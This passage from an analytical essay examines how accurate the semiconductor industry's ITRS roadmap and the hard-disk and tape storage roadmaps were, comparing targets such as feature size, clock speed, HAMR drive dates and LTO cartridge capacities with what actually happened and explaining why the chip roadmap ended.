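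The remaining possible explanation is demand, which the Internet boom raised sharply. Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, tested this explanation with data on the 14 nodes Intel adopted between 1971 and 2008. In Pillai's model, a chip maker waits until the best equipment on the market is sufficiently better than its own before buying. Higher demand makes waiting more costly, so the firm should buy more often and accept a smaller improvement each time. Intel did buy more often, and the average gap between its nodes fell from 4.35 years before 1990 to 2.10 years in the 1990s. But the improvements did not get smaller in a way that would explain this, and each new node in the 1990s still cut transistor size by about 30 percent. The gap also stayed at about two years when demand collapsed after 2000.

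Pillai concludes that equipment suppliers had begun to innovate about twice as fast. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that the boom simply made Intel a more eager buyer, although it covers only 14 nodes. But the model takes the suppliers' pace as given, so it doesn't explain why they sped up. They may have been responding to the roadmap, to orders from new chip makers in Korea and Taiwan, or to the boom itself, which could have led them to spend more on research.

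In his 2018 paper, Flamm wrote that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace of innovation for more than a decade. This was close to his conclusion nine years earlier, and he offered no new test of it, so the paper did not settle the matter. He also had ties to SEMATECH. As a Defense Department official, he had helped devise the policy of opening it to foreign firms, and he later worked for the consortium as a consultant.

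The evidence that the roadmap helped sustain the faster pace is stronger than the evidence that it caused the speed-up. Intel introduced a new node every two years from 90 nanometres in 2004 to 14 nanometres in 2014. That required many separate suppliers to deliver on time repeatedly, and a shared timetable plausibly helped them do so.

### Was Moore's law self-fulfilling?

The industry had a timetable of sorts before it had a roadmap. People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that chips improved at the predicted rate because firms expected them to and planned accordingly. Flamm suggests that, up to the 1980s, companies kept to the schedule because they believed their competitors would, even though it was probably not the most profitable schedule for them. He points out that no law of physics required this pace. Moore's original forecast in 1965 did not even depend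 on smaller features, since Moore thought the methods of the day could fit 65,000 components on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon.

The prediction kept changing, which is a difficulty for this argument. In 1965 Moore expected the number of components on a chip to double every year. In 1975 he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The popular figure later became 18 months. In memory chips, transistor density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Moore later doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Moore's law looked accurate partly because people adjusted it to fit what had happened.

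In the early years, competition probably did more than belief in Moore's law to set the pace. Around 1980, most American firms ran into technical trouble with the 64-kilobit memory chip. Earlier, when they had the market to themselves, such a delay would have made the whole generation late. But Japanese firms, which had made safer improvements to the previous design, reached the market almost two years before most of them and took control of it. After that, memory makers had to keep up whether or not they believed in Moore's law.

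By the mid-1980s people in the industry identified this pace with Moore's law and could plan by it. From then on, their expectations may well have reinforced the pace, and the roadmaps turned a general expectation into dates for particular technologies. But expecting the pace did not guarantee it. In 2007 Intel built its marketing around the two-year cycle, under the name "tick-tock", yet in early 2018 it was projecting a gap of about four years between its 14-nanometre and 10-nanometre products.

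### Why firms could not slow down

Two-year nodes were expensive because each one required new research and new factory equipment. Flamm reports repeated calls within the industry to slow the cycle and improve profits, but chip makers mostly did not respond. He argues that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if the rest of the industry does the same, and may lose heavily if the others keep going.

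Rival chip makers are in a different position from the machine maker and the resist maker. Suppose two rivals would each earn $60 million if both moved to three-year nodes, and $40 million if both stayed on two-year nodes. If only one slows down, the faster firm wins most of the customers and earns $80 million, while the slower one earns $10 million. Each firm therefore earns more on two-year nodes whatever its rival does. It earns $80 million instead of $60 million if the rival slows down, and $40 million instead of $10 million if the rival doesn't. So both stay on two-year nodes and earn $40 million each, although each would earn $60 million if both slowed down.

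Publishing a three-year date does not change these figures. Suppliers who agree on a faster date want to keep to it because their products are useful only together, but rivals who agree on a slower date each have a reason to break the agreement. A timetable without penalties can therefore speed up an industry more easily than slow it down, which is also relevant to racing between AI companies.

The record fits this reasoning. Chip makers ignored the 1999 edition's call for a longer cycle. The 2000 edition projected a return to three years between nodes after 2005, but Intel continued to introduce a new node every two years. Intel slowed only after 2014, by which time new nodes had become much harder and more expensive to develop.

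### Permission to plan together

Competition authorities might have objected if chip makers had managed to enforce a later date, because rivals who agree on when to introduce new technology may be agreeing to compete less. Even an agreement to go faster requires them to discuss plans they would normally keep from one another.

American firms could do this partly because of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than condemn it automatically. A venture that has registered with the government and loses an antitrust case pays only for the actual harm, instead of the usual triple damages. SEMATECH, which hosted work on the American roadmap, had registered. Flamm believes the Act was important in making the roadmap feasible. He also thinks it helped the international version, because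 other countries tended to follow the United States in enforcing competition law.

The protection was only partial, and Flamm was uneasy about how far firms might try to extend it. Besides the return to three-year nodes, recent roadmaps had proposed quadrupling the capacity of memory chips every four years instead of every three. He accepted that the slower pace might have technical reasons, and he considered the process open and transparent. But competitors who set technical targets together can also discuss how those targets will affect their profits. He warned that governments might one day have to reconsider where to draw the line between cooperation and collusion in an industry whose roadmap no single government oversaw.

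## How accurate the chip roadmap was, and why it ended

The roadmap's planners underestimated how fast features would shrink and overestimated most other things, including chip and wafer sizes, clock speeds and how soon new materials would arrive. They were better at identifying problems than at predicting when they would be solved. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of their errors, so these conclusions rest on individual targets, and well-known mistakes are easier to find than successes that drew little attention.

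### Targets and outcomes

The table below compares targets from five editions of the roadmap with what happened. Spencer and Seidel give the 1992 and 1994 targets, and the Semiconductor Industry Association published those of 1997. The 1999 clock speeds appear in *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), the summary tables of the 2000 update. Kahng (2002), a chip design researcher who worked on the roadmap, reproduces the 2001 clock speeds. Most of the outcomes come from chip makers' announcements.

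| Edition | Target | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100-nanometre features in 2007 | Samsung began mass-producing 60-nanometre-class memory chips in 2007 | Too slow |
| 1994 | 70-nanometre features in 2010 | Samsung began mass-producing 30-nanometre-class memory chips in 2010 | Too slow |
| 1992 | 16-gigabit memory chips in 2007 | New chips held 1 or 2 gigabits | Too fast |
| 1992 | Logic chips of 1,250 square mm in 2007 | Intel's Core 2 Duo desktop processor measured 143, and its largest server chip about 600 | Too fast |
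| 1992 | Wafers of 200 to 400 mm in 2007 | 300 mm | Too vague to be wrong |
| 1997 | Wafers of 450 mm in 2009 | Chip makers never adopted them | Too fast |
| 1999 | New gate insulator by 2004 | Intel introduced one in 2007 | Too fast |
| 1999 | Local clock of 10 GHz in 2011 | PC processors ran at up to about 4 GHz | Too fast |
| 2001 | Clock of 4.0 GHz in 2004 | 3.8 GHz | About right |
| 2001 | Clock of 6.7 GHz in 2007 | PC processors were no faster than in 2004 | Too fast |
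| 2001 | A successor to optical lithography for the 45-nanometre node, due in 2010 | Extreme ultraviolet light entered mass production in 2018 and 2019 | Too fast |

A full study would need to account for changing definitions. In 1997 a target's date meant the year of first shipment from a site that made more than 10,000 units. By 2000 it meant the year when shipments passed 10,000 units a month, with a second company starting production within three months. A node could therefore appear to slip just because the planners had adopted a stricter definition.

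The accuracy of the feature-size forecast also depends on the measure. The 1992 target was 100 nanometres in 2007. The planners came to define a node by the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one wire to the same point on the next, and by that measure the industry beat the target by several years. But the target was nearly right for Intel's wiring. According to Intel's published descriptions, the finest wires in its processors had a half-pitch of 105 nanometres in the "65-nanometre" process of 2005 and 80 nanometres in the "45-nanometre" process of 2007.

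### Why the errors ran in both directions

The roadmap's targets for chip area were too ambitious, even though features shrank on time. The 1992 planners wanted about 67 times as many gates on a logic chip by 2007, but shrinking features from 0.5 to 0.1 micrometres would fit only 25 times as many into the same area, so they also planned for larger chips. The 1997 edition projected that new processors in 2006 would measure 520 square millimetres and have 200 million transistors. Intel's Core 2 Duo, launched that year, had 291 million transistors on 143 square millimetres, about five times as many per square centimetre as the planners had expected.

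Successive editions lowered the target area for a processor. The 1992 edition gave 1,250 square millimetres for 2007, and the 1997 edition gave 620 for 2009. Slides that Rusu (2001) presented at Intel show 468 for 2008. In *System Drivers* (2001), the ITRS chapter on the products that set the requirements for everything else, the planners kept the area constant throughout the roadmap's 15 years, at 140 square millimetres for desktop processors and 310 for server processors. They reasoned that more logic would use more power than the package could handle, and that beyond a certain point more memory would not be worth its cost.

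Larger wafers failed for economic reasons too. The roadmap's date for 450-millimetre wafers moved from 2009 in the 1997 edition to 2014 in the 1999 edition, then to around 2013 in the next. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) reports that two speakers at an industry panel in April 2014 doubted the economics would ever justify the change. About 80 percent of the cost of a wafer was in tools that process it by area, and a 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. If that 80 percent rises in proportion to area and the rest stays the same, the larger wafer costs 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2, or 2.0 times as much. Each square centimetre is then only 11 percent cheaper, and achieving that saving requires replacing nearly every machine in the factory.

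Feature size was different because companies competed on it. The 1997 planners wrote that leading firms treated the roadmap's figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule. The planners expected many of the figures to be obsolete within two to three years, which they counted as a measure of success. Engineers also had several ways to print smaller features, so they could fail with one method and still meet the date with another.

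Most of the targets that proved too ambitious fell into two groups. Some extended trends, such as growth in clock speed and chip area, towards a limit on heat or cost. Others depended on replacing an established technology with one that nobody had yet used in a factory. Copper wiring was an exception to the second pattern. The 1997 planners wanted it to replace aluminium, and two years later some companies were already using it.

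### Clock speed: the warning and the numbers

A processor's clock sets how many steps the processor can take each second. For decades clocks sped up as transistors shrank, without overheating the chip. This was possible because engineers could shrink a transistor while keeping the power used in each square centimetre constant, using a method that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out in 1974. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Shrinking its dimensions by 30 percent also cuts its capacitance by 30 percent. If the voltage falls by 30 percent too and the frequency rises by 40 percent, the transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.48 times as much power. It also takes up about half the area, so the heat per square centimetre hardly changes.

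If the voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98. Each transistor then uses almost as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles in a single generation.

The planners identified this problem in the 1999 edition of the ITRS. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and lowering this threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. Engineers therefore had to keep the threshold roughly constant while the supply voltage fell towards it. The planners warned that from the 100-nanometre node it would be quite difficult to combine speed, low leakage and acceptable power.

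Two years later, the planners explained in *System Drivers* why clock speed had been doubling with each generation. Faster transistors accounted for a factor of only 1.4. The other 1.4 came from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps. Designers measure a step by how many basic logic gates a signal can pass through in one clock period, and this had fallen from 32 at the 180-nanometre node to 26 at 130 nanometres. The practical minimum was about 14 to 16, because the processor still had to add two numbers or fetch data from its nearest memory within a step. Going from 26 to 16 would raise clock speed by one last factor of 1.6. The planners expected designers to reach that limit at the 90-nanometre node, due in 2004, and wrote that the historical trend "will not continue".

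They also said designers would instead put several processing units, or cores, on one chip. Two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the work of one. Their combined power is 2 × C × (V/2)² × (f/2), a quarter of the single core's. PC makers began selling dual-core processors in 2005.

This was a good warning, made three years before Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004. Ten years after that release, standard commercial chips had still not doubled its speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The 1999 warning about power came two years earlier. But the planners did not fully apply the warning to their numbers. The 2001 clock targets rose by 32 percent a year from 2001 to 2005 and then by 14 percent a year to 2007. This slowdown followed from the argument about shorter steps, but the targets still included the gains from faster transistors. In reality,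 power limits removed most of those gains as well. The planners had evidence for this in the same edition, where they calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages by more than 20 times within 15 years.

The 1999 edition also had a second, slower clock for signals crossing the whole chip, with targets of 3.0 GHz in 2011 and 3.6 GHz in 2014. PC processors ran at close to these speeds in those years, but not for the reason the planners expected, which was that long wires would slow the signals. The planners had dropped this limit by 2001 because designers could let a signal take several clock periods to cross the chip.

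A wrong clock target mattered because other working groups used it. Kahng explains that the design group set the maximum clock frequency, chip size and total power for the whole roadmap. In *System Drivers*, the planners admitted that people had treated past trends in clock frequency as requirements for future transistors. To meet those requirements, transistor engineers specified extremely thin insulators and accepted large leakage currents, which made the power problem worse.

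The warning also failed to persuade some people who should have known about it. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, predicted processors running at 30 GHz by 2010, although his colleague Fred Pollack had been showing engineers since 1999 that the heat from each square centimetre of a processor was rising towards that of a nuclear reactor.

### Other problems named early and solved late

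The planners had a similar result with the insulator under a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. As transistors shrank, this layer of silicon dioxide became so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. The 1999 planners proposed replacing it with a "high-κ" material, which can be thicker with the same electrical effect. They needed the new material by 2004 and called this the highest-risk problem in building transistors, because so little time remained.

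They were right about the problem and the solution. But in 2001 they moved the date to around 2005 and predicted that low-power chips would need the material first. It first reached the market in 2007, in Intel's high-performance processors. In the meantime, chip makers had got through two more nodes with other improvements, such as stretching the silicon so that current flowed more easily.

*The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a 2017 talk in which Paolo Gargini, an Intel executive who chaired the roadmap for many years, offered an explanation for delays of this kind. He argued that academic and laboratory research takes about ten years before manufacturers can take over, and that more money hardly shortens it. He credited the high-κ work to imec, a Belgian research centre, and said it had not been managed at SEMATECH, the American consortium, where everyone worried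 about helping competitors. The ten-year rule suggests that a roadmap can set useful dates for technologies already in laboratories, but that a date five years away for an untried one is mostly a hope.

The FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of a raised strip of silicon, followed the same course. The executive summary of the ITRS (2001) said that such designs might enter manufacturing by about 2007. Intel's first processors with FinFETs went on sale in 2012.

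The forecasts for insulators between wires were also too optimistic, and this miss was more expensive. Signals in neighbouring wires slow each other down less when the material between them has a low dielectric constant, or κ. Silicon dioxide has a κ of about 4, and air has a κ of 1. The 1997 planners expected a series of new "low-κ" materials and warned that the industry had never introduced new materials so quickly. Even so, the wiring tables of the late 1990s called for a κ of about 2 or lower by the mid-2000s. The usual way to reach such values is to fill the material with tiny holes, but this weakens it, and the layer must survive polishing and packaging. In the 2010s, factories were still using insulators with a κ of about 2.5.

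An anonymous reader who claimed to have worked on such materials left an angry comment under Semiconductor Digest's report on the 2013 edition. The reader called the targets fantasies and estimated that companies and universities had wasted more than a billion dollars trying to meet them. The reader gave no basis for the figure, but impossible targets could plausibly cause such waste. Suppliers use published targets to judge what customers will want, so they can spend years researching how to meet an impossible one.

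The roadmap's longest-running error was about lithography. In 1997 the planners expected printing with 193-nanometre light to reach its physical limits near 100 nanometres, after which a completely different method would be needed. In 2001 they moved the limit to the 45-nanometre node and named extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, and electron beams as possible successors. They also expected factories to use 157-nanometre light in the meantime, which never entered production.

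Instead, engineers kept improving the 193-nanometre machines. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, and later split one dense pattern into several exposures. EUV was still not ready in 2014. It entered mass production in 2018 and 2019, at nodes named "7 nanometres". The planners had picked the right successor, but they were wrong about when the industry would need it and when it would work. *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* traces premature predictions of the end of optical lithography back to 1977.

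The roadmap marked requirements with no known solution in red. In 1999 the planners warned that this "Red Brick Wall" could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they brought the date forward to as early as 2003. Chip makers passed the 100-nanometre mark without stopping. The warning failed as a prediction, but it served its purpose if it led laboratories to solve the problems in time. A reader in 1999 could have relied on the list to show where the difficulties lay, but had little reason to conclude from it that progress would end there.

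### Why the joint roadmap ended

By the 2010s the roadmap had lost several of the conditions that had made it useful. One was that many companies moved to each new node. In 2017 only four were still building leading-edge factories for chips other than memory: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries dropped out the next year. A new factory cost about $10 billion, and by a common rule of thumb the cost doubled every four years.

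A shared timetable is most valuable when many suppliers and customers can't easily find out one another's plans. A machine maker with three or four large customers can ask each of them privately. The customers also have less reason to publish their plans, since the date of a firm's next manufacturing process may decide whether it or a rival wins a contract. When only a few firms remain, they can start competing on research that dozens of firms once shared.

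The measure at the centre of the roadmap had also lost its physical meaning. In a one-micrometre process, the transistor's gate had been one micrometre across. McLellan writes that by 2017 it was hard to find anything 10 nanometres across in a "10-nanometre" process. The names still roughly indicated the order of generations, and Gargini defended them as "equivalent scaling", meaning that the chip improved about as much as it would have if everything had shrunk. But suppliers need actual dimensions to build their machines. Each company also chose its own names, so two firms' processes with the same number could differ in transistor density.

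The uses of chips had diverged as well. In the early editions, the planners assumed that a new node would serve every kind of product. In 2001 they acknowledged that this was no longer true, because phones, servers and wireless equipment needed different combinations of technologies at different times. A phone chip must conserve battery power and combine radio, memory and processor in a small space, while a server chip needs fast connections to large amounts of memory. Smaller features help both chips but are not enough for either.

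Semiconductor Digest reports that Gargini saw the need for change in 2010, as tablet computers became popular, and told the working groups in 2012. *ITRS 2.0* (Carballo, Chan and colleagues, 2014) set out the new approach, which started from products such as smartphones and small servers and worked back to the technologies they needed. Seven groups replaced the old structure. One, "More Moore", continued the work on shrinking features. Others covered areas such as connecting systems to the outside world, combining separately made parts, and devices that might one day replace the standard transistor.

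The committee's usual schedule called for a new edition at the end of 2014, but it didn't publish one. The last edition, called ITRS 2.0, was dated 2015 and appeared in 2016. The planners were now working from several products instead of one, so they no longer had a single row whose date could set every group's requirements.

### The successors, and whether anyone missed the old roadmap

The IEEE took over the international work in 2016, with Gargini as chairman. Its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* keeps the 15-year horizon and many of the old subjects, including lithography, factories and measurement. But it starts at a higher level, with computer systems and the applications people run on them. Since 2018 it has also covered quantum computing and electronics that work at very low temperatures.

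The United States has a separate plan, the *Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies Roadmap* of 2023. The Semiconductor Research Corporation led the work, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and government contributed. Much of the roadmap covers packaging, because designers increasingly build a product from several smaller chips connected in one package.

In *New Roadmap for Microelectronics*, Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues (2024) present this plan as filling a gap, arguing that the end of the ITRS in 2015 "left a void, leading to years of disjointed efforts". The claim deserves some caution because the IEEE's roadmap began within a year, although chip makers may have paid less attention to it. Refai-Ahmed and Zhirnov also have an interest in this claim, since the ITRS's *IRC Overview* (2013) lists both as contributors to the old roadmap and their paper promotes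 its replacement. Showing that research became disjointed would take evidence such as duplicated projects, or suppliers whose products arrived at different times.

Chips kept improving. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, began volume production of its "7-nanometre" chips in 2018, "5-nanometre" in 2020, "3-nanometre" in 2022 and "2-nanometre" in 2025. It planned these steps on its own roadmap and worked directly with its suppliers and customers. Intel, which had done more than any other company to keep the old two-year pace, fell years behind its own schedule in the same period. A few very large firms can evidently coordinate a supply chain without a public roadmap, at least for the next generation or two of chips.

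This does not settle whether the joint roadmap had become unnecessary. If Gargini is right that research needs about ten years to reach manufacturers, much of the technology that factories adopted up to 2025 began as research while the old roadmap was still in use. EUV, for example, had been on it since the 1990s. Any harm from losing the roadmap would appear first in technologies that laboratories should have started on after 2016, which would only now be reaching production.

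## Roadmaps for disk and tape storage

Makers of hard disks and magnetic tape also write joint roadmaps, which are still in use, unlike the chip makers' old one. Both store data as tiny magnetised patches on a moving surface, and both industries plan around areal density, the number of bits stored per unit of surface area. Disk makers have missed their long-range targets by wide margins since about 2010. Tape makers have come closer, but they have cut their targets too.

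### Why areal density suits a roadmap

Drives write data in parallel tracks, so areal density is the number of tracks per inch multiplied by the number of bits per inch along each track. Raising either number fits more data on the same parts, which lowers the cost per byte.

The tape industry's 2019 roadmap set a target of 278 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch by 2029, according to the abstract of a talk at CERN, the physics research center. The table below breaks down this target. The first two columns come from *The Future of Tape* by Lantz (2024), who manages tape research at IBM. The third assumes that the 2029 product packs bits along the track as tightly as in the laboratory.

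| | Product, 2021 | Laboratory, 2020 | Target for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks per inch | 21,900 | 452,000 | 396,000 |
| Bits per inch of track | 545,000 | 702,000 | 702,000 |
| Gigabits per square inch | 11.9 | 317 | 278 |

The roadmap's 2029 target of 396,000 tracks per inch makes each track 64 nanometres wide. The sensor that reads the track must be narrower, because the tape shifts sideways as it runs past the head. The roadmap's method leaves a margin of 2 × √2 × 3 times the standard deviation of the head's position error. IBM reduced this error to 3.2 nanometres in the laboratory, which gives a margin of 27 nanometres and leaves 37 for the sensor. Sensors in existing products are about 1,000 nanometres wide. If the error were 5 nanometres, the margin would grow to 42 and the sensor would have to shrink to 22. A sensor that narrow picks up less signal, so the tape would need better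 magnetic particles. The target therefore sets requirements for the engineers who work on sensors, tracking and tape.

Density also has known physical limits. To read smaller bits clearly, engineers need smaller magnetic grains, but heat can flip small grains and erase the data. A material that holds its magnetisation more firmly prevents this, but writing to it takes a stronger magnetic field. The storage chapter of the IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update* (2023) reports that disk heads had reached the limits of known materials by 2023, and that conventional disk recording could reach not much more than 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch. Tape was still far from this limit. The densest tape of 2023 had about 1/42 the density of a disk, but a cartridge could hold more than a ten-disk drive because it has about 100 times the surface area.

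Areal density doesn't measure speed. Disk capacity is growing faster than the rate at which a drive can find data, so each terabyte becomes slower to reach. The IEEE lists this among the disk industry's possible showstoppers.

### Who writes the roadmaps

The Information Storage Industry Consortium (INSIC) publishes the tape roadmap, with editions in 2015, 2019 and 2024. The 2019 edition is based on its contributors' expertise and on interviews with analysts and other specialists, according to a summary reposted by the tape reseller BackupWorks.

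For disks, the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium had 12 founding members in 2010 and shared a roadmap every year, according to the technology news site HEXUS. Its successor, the Advanced Storage Research Consortium, issued a roadmap in 2022 that extends to 2035. Technology leaders from the member institutions met and agreed on it, according to StorageNewsletter's *R&D* (2023), and its three authors came from Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba, the only companies that still make hard disks.

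Tape has a second roadmap with a different purpose. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Quantum control Linear Tape-Open (LTO), a standard that lets customers use cartridges and drives from different manufacturers. Their roadmap gives the capacity of each future generation but no dates, so it is closer to a product plan than a technology roadmap. The IEEE had to estimate release dates from past releases, which came about two and a half years apart.

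### The long wait for heat-assisted recording

In 2014 the disk consortium set a target of 10 terabits per square inch by 2025, up from 0.86. Reaching it meant raising density by 25 percent a year for 11 years. Computerworld reported that the target implied drives of 100 terabytes.

The largest drive in use in early 2026 held 44 terabytes. Seagate had put it into production at two large cloud companies by March, according to Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026). *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) gives a density of about 1.8 terabits per square inch for the densest disks on sale in 2024, alongside Seagate's 32-terabyte drive. Both drives had ten disks, so the 44-terabyte model should store about 2.5 terabits per square inch, a quarter of the consortium's target. The shortfall in capacity was smaller than the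 shortfall in density because makers had filled their drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air and let them fit more disks by making them thinner and placing them closer together. Lantz writes that conventional drives had run out of room at about five disks.

The consortium was counting on heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR. A laser heats a tiny spot on the disk, which briefly makes the material easy to magnetise. The head writes the bit, the spot cools, and the bit becomes stable. This lets engineers use small grains of a material that the head could not write to without heat.

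Seagate put out its first big press release about HAMR in 2002. At a 2009 workshop, the company showed a roadmap in which HAMR took over in 2010 (DSHR's Blog, *After A Decade, HAMR Is Still Nearly Here*, 2020). The later dates in the table come from slides by the disk maker HGST (2013), Computerworld, IEEE slides on its storage roadmap (2017), and DSHR's Blog (*HAMR-ing Home My Point*, 2019).

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | HAMR drives expected |
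|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Seagate | 2010 |
| 2013 | HGST, for the industry | 2016 or 2017 |
| 2014 | Seagate | 2016 |
| 2017 | IEEE roadmap committee | 2018 or 2019 |
| 2019 | Seagate | 2020 |

Seagate shipped a limited number of 20-terabyte HAMR drives in December 2020, but high-volume production began only around the start of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* attributes the last few years of delay to an unreliable component for focusing the laser's heat, an iron-platinum disk coating that did not stand up well to repeated heating, and yield problems at the factories. These are problems of making a working device durable and cheap, which a laboratory demonstration of density does not test.

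The older technology also kept improving. Western Digital planned to sell a 40-terabyte drive without HAMR in 2026, which left Seagate with a lead in capacity of only 10 percent. Chip makers had also kept extending their existing lithography while its successor ran late, but they still met or beat their targets for feature size. The disk makers' stopgaps raised capacity but did little for density. One of them, overlapping the tracks like roof shingles, adds 10 to 18 percent, and a maker can get that gain only once.

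Targets set over a shorter period were more accurate. In 2023 the IEEE set targets for 2025 of 40 terabytes per drive and more than 2 terabits per square inch, and Seagate's 44-terabyte drive passed both within a few months of that year's end. But companies' own plans continued to slip. Seagate was aiming for drives of 50 terabytes or more by 2025, according to the same IEEE chapter. In 2024 Seagate projected disks of over 5 terabytes each, enough for a 50-terabyte drive, by 2026. By July 2026 it expected customers to start testing such drives in 2027, according to Shilov (2026), *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*.

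### Tape: laboratory records and smaller cartridges

In 2014 the LTO companies announced a tenth generation, LTO-10, that would hold 48 terabytes. DSHR's Blog (2015), which usually mocks such projections, summarised an IBM presentation that projected LTO-10 for around 2022, and called tape's roadmap "very credible". LTO-9 came out in 2021 with a capacity of 18 terabytes. *LTO Group Pushes Roadmap Out to Generation 14* (Woodie, 2022) reported that the companies promised in 2022 to double capacity with every generation, which put LTO-10 at 36 terabytes.

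LTO-10 went on sale in 2025 with 30 terabytes, TechRadar reported, less than both the original and the reduced target. In November 2025 the companies announced a 40-terabyte LTO-10 cartridge, according to StorageNewsletter's *LTO Program Announces New 40TB LTO-10 Tape Cartridge Specifications* (2025). Its tape uses aramid, a plastic film that is more stable than the usual polyester but costs more. IBM now sells both sizes. The larger cartridge exceeds the reduced target but holds a sixth less than the original target.

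Because of the miss, anyone who planned an archive around 48-terabyte cartridges has to buy 60 percent more cartridges at 30 terabytes each, and more shelves and robots to hold them. Storing 100 petabytes (100,000 terabytes) takes 3,334 cartridges instead of 2,084.

BackupWorks reports that the companies also cut their target for LTO-14 from 576 terabytes to 365. To reach that from 40 terabytes in four generations, they would have to multiply capacity by about 1.7 each generation, instead of doubling it as in the old plan.

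INSIC's 2019 roadmap was even more ambitious. According to Fujifilm's *Future Tape Technology*, it called for cartridge capacity to grow from 20 terabytes in 2019 to 723 terabytes in 2029. At a constant annual growth rate, capacity would have reached 84 terabytes in 2023, but the largest cartridge IBM released that year, for its TS1170 drive, held 50 terabytes.

IBM and Sony recorded 201 gigabits per square inch on tape in 2017, and IBM and Fujifilm reached 317 in 2020, enough for a 580-terabyte cartridge. The 2020 result exceeded the density target for 2029, so physics was not what held tape back. But the experiment used a single recording channel, while a product writes 32 tracks at once on a flexible tape whose width changes with temperature and humidity. A customer may also need to read the tape years later on a different drive. The experiment was therefore good evidence that the density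 was possible, but it gave little indication of when products would reach it.

Commercial incentives probably also contributed. IBM's 50-terabyte cartridge of 2023 held slightly more than LTO-10's original target and came only about a year after the date expected for that target. It used aramid film and a new magnetic material, and its drive could not read older cartridges. The LTO companies could have made similar choices sooner, but they also had to consider price and compatibility. TechRadar's *Next-gen 36TB tape will land sooner rather than later* argues that LTO has so little competition in archival storage that its owners can afford to delay. The companies give reliability and expected demand as their reasons for the lower targets, and the published figures are consistent with either explanation.

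By 2024 INSIC's roadmap had moved closer to the historical trend. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the density growth in its newest roadmap at 28 percent a year, compared with 27 percent achieved in LTO products since 2012. For disks they give 15 percent planned and 8 percent achieved. These figures compare planned growth with past growth, so they show how optimistic each industry is but not yet which roadmap is accurate. Both researchers work for IBM, which sells tape.

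### Fewer firms and a promise to customers

Storage has far fewer firms to coordinate than chip making had when its roadmap began. A talk summarised in *Library of Congress* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) listed IBM as the only developer of tape drives, and Fujifilm and Sony as the only makers of LTO tape. Seagate and Western Digital make their own heads and disks, so much of the coordination happens within each company.

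When disk makers depend on a supplier, they can talk to it directly. HAMR disks need a glass base, which only Hoya of Japan makes. Tom's Hardware quotes Hoya's chief executive as saying the company had already arranged equipment to supply a second customer in 2027 and was watching a possible third.

The disk roadmap also did not lead manufacturers to adopt the same technology. Engineers from all three companies helped write the 2022 edition, yet Seagate committed to HAMR while Toshiba and Western Digital each extended a different older method. The roadmap was more useful for research. The IEEE credits the two disk consortia with guiding long-term programmes and encouraging collaboration across the industry.

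Customers have more use for storage roadmaps than they had for the chip roadmap. Seagate's chief executive says that large cloud companies plan their infrastructure five, seven or even ten years ahead. At the 2024 meeting that DSHR's Blog describes, Microsoft, which runs very large archives, said that uncertainty about roadmaps, capacities and costs was one of its difficulties. An archive often outlasts the drives that wrote it, so its owner needs to know that compatible equipment will remain on sale and that a larger generation will follow. The LTO roadmap offers that assurance even when a generation is late or small. The assurance includes compatibility between generations, which the companies have delivered less reliably. LTO-9 drives can read and write LTO-8 cartridges, but LTO-10 drives cannot read any earlier generation.

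### The right technology with the wrong date

Seagate's 2009 roadmap named the right technology, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), but predicted it about 14 years too early. The forecast was therefore useful for deciding what to research but not what to buy. A laboratory that began work on HAMR because of it made a good choice, but a data centre that left space for the drives in 2011 would have had to buy something else.

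Even the first of these judgements relies on hindsight. In 2017 Western Digital dropped HAMR for a rival method that used microwaves, and expected its first product in 2019. By 2024 the company had released no such product and no longer mentioned the method, and it now plans to sell HAMR drives from about 2027. In 2019 backers of both technologies said they were about a year away, so a reader of the roadmaps could not have told which one was only delayed.

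A delay in one technology also delays its successor. In 2009 Seagate expected to replace HAMR around 2015 with bit-patterned media, in which each bit has its own island of magnetic material. The 2014 roadmap put this step in 2021. By 2023 the IEEE reported that the industry regarded it as advanced research, more than ten years from volume production. Between 2014 and 2023, the target date for 10 terabits per square inch, which depended on combining the two technologies, slipped 12 years, from 2025 to 2037.

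The disk makers could have given earlier warning by setting dates for overcoming the technical obstacles as well as for releasing the product. A drive due in 2016 needed a heating component that would survive years of use, and a roadmap could have stated how many hours that component had to last by 2014. If the best component available then had failed after a fraction of that time, customers would have had two years' notice, and the makers would have had a reason to fund alternatives sooner.

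## AI roadmaps since the 1980s and what became of them

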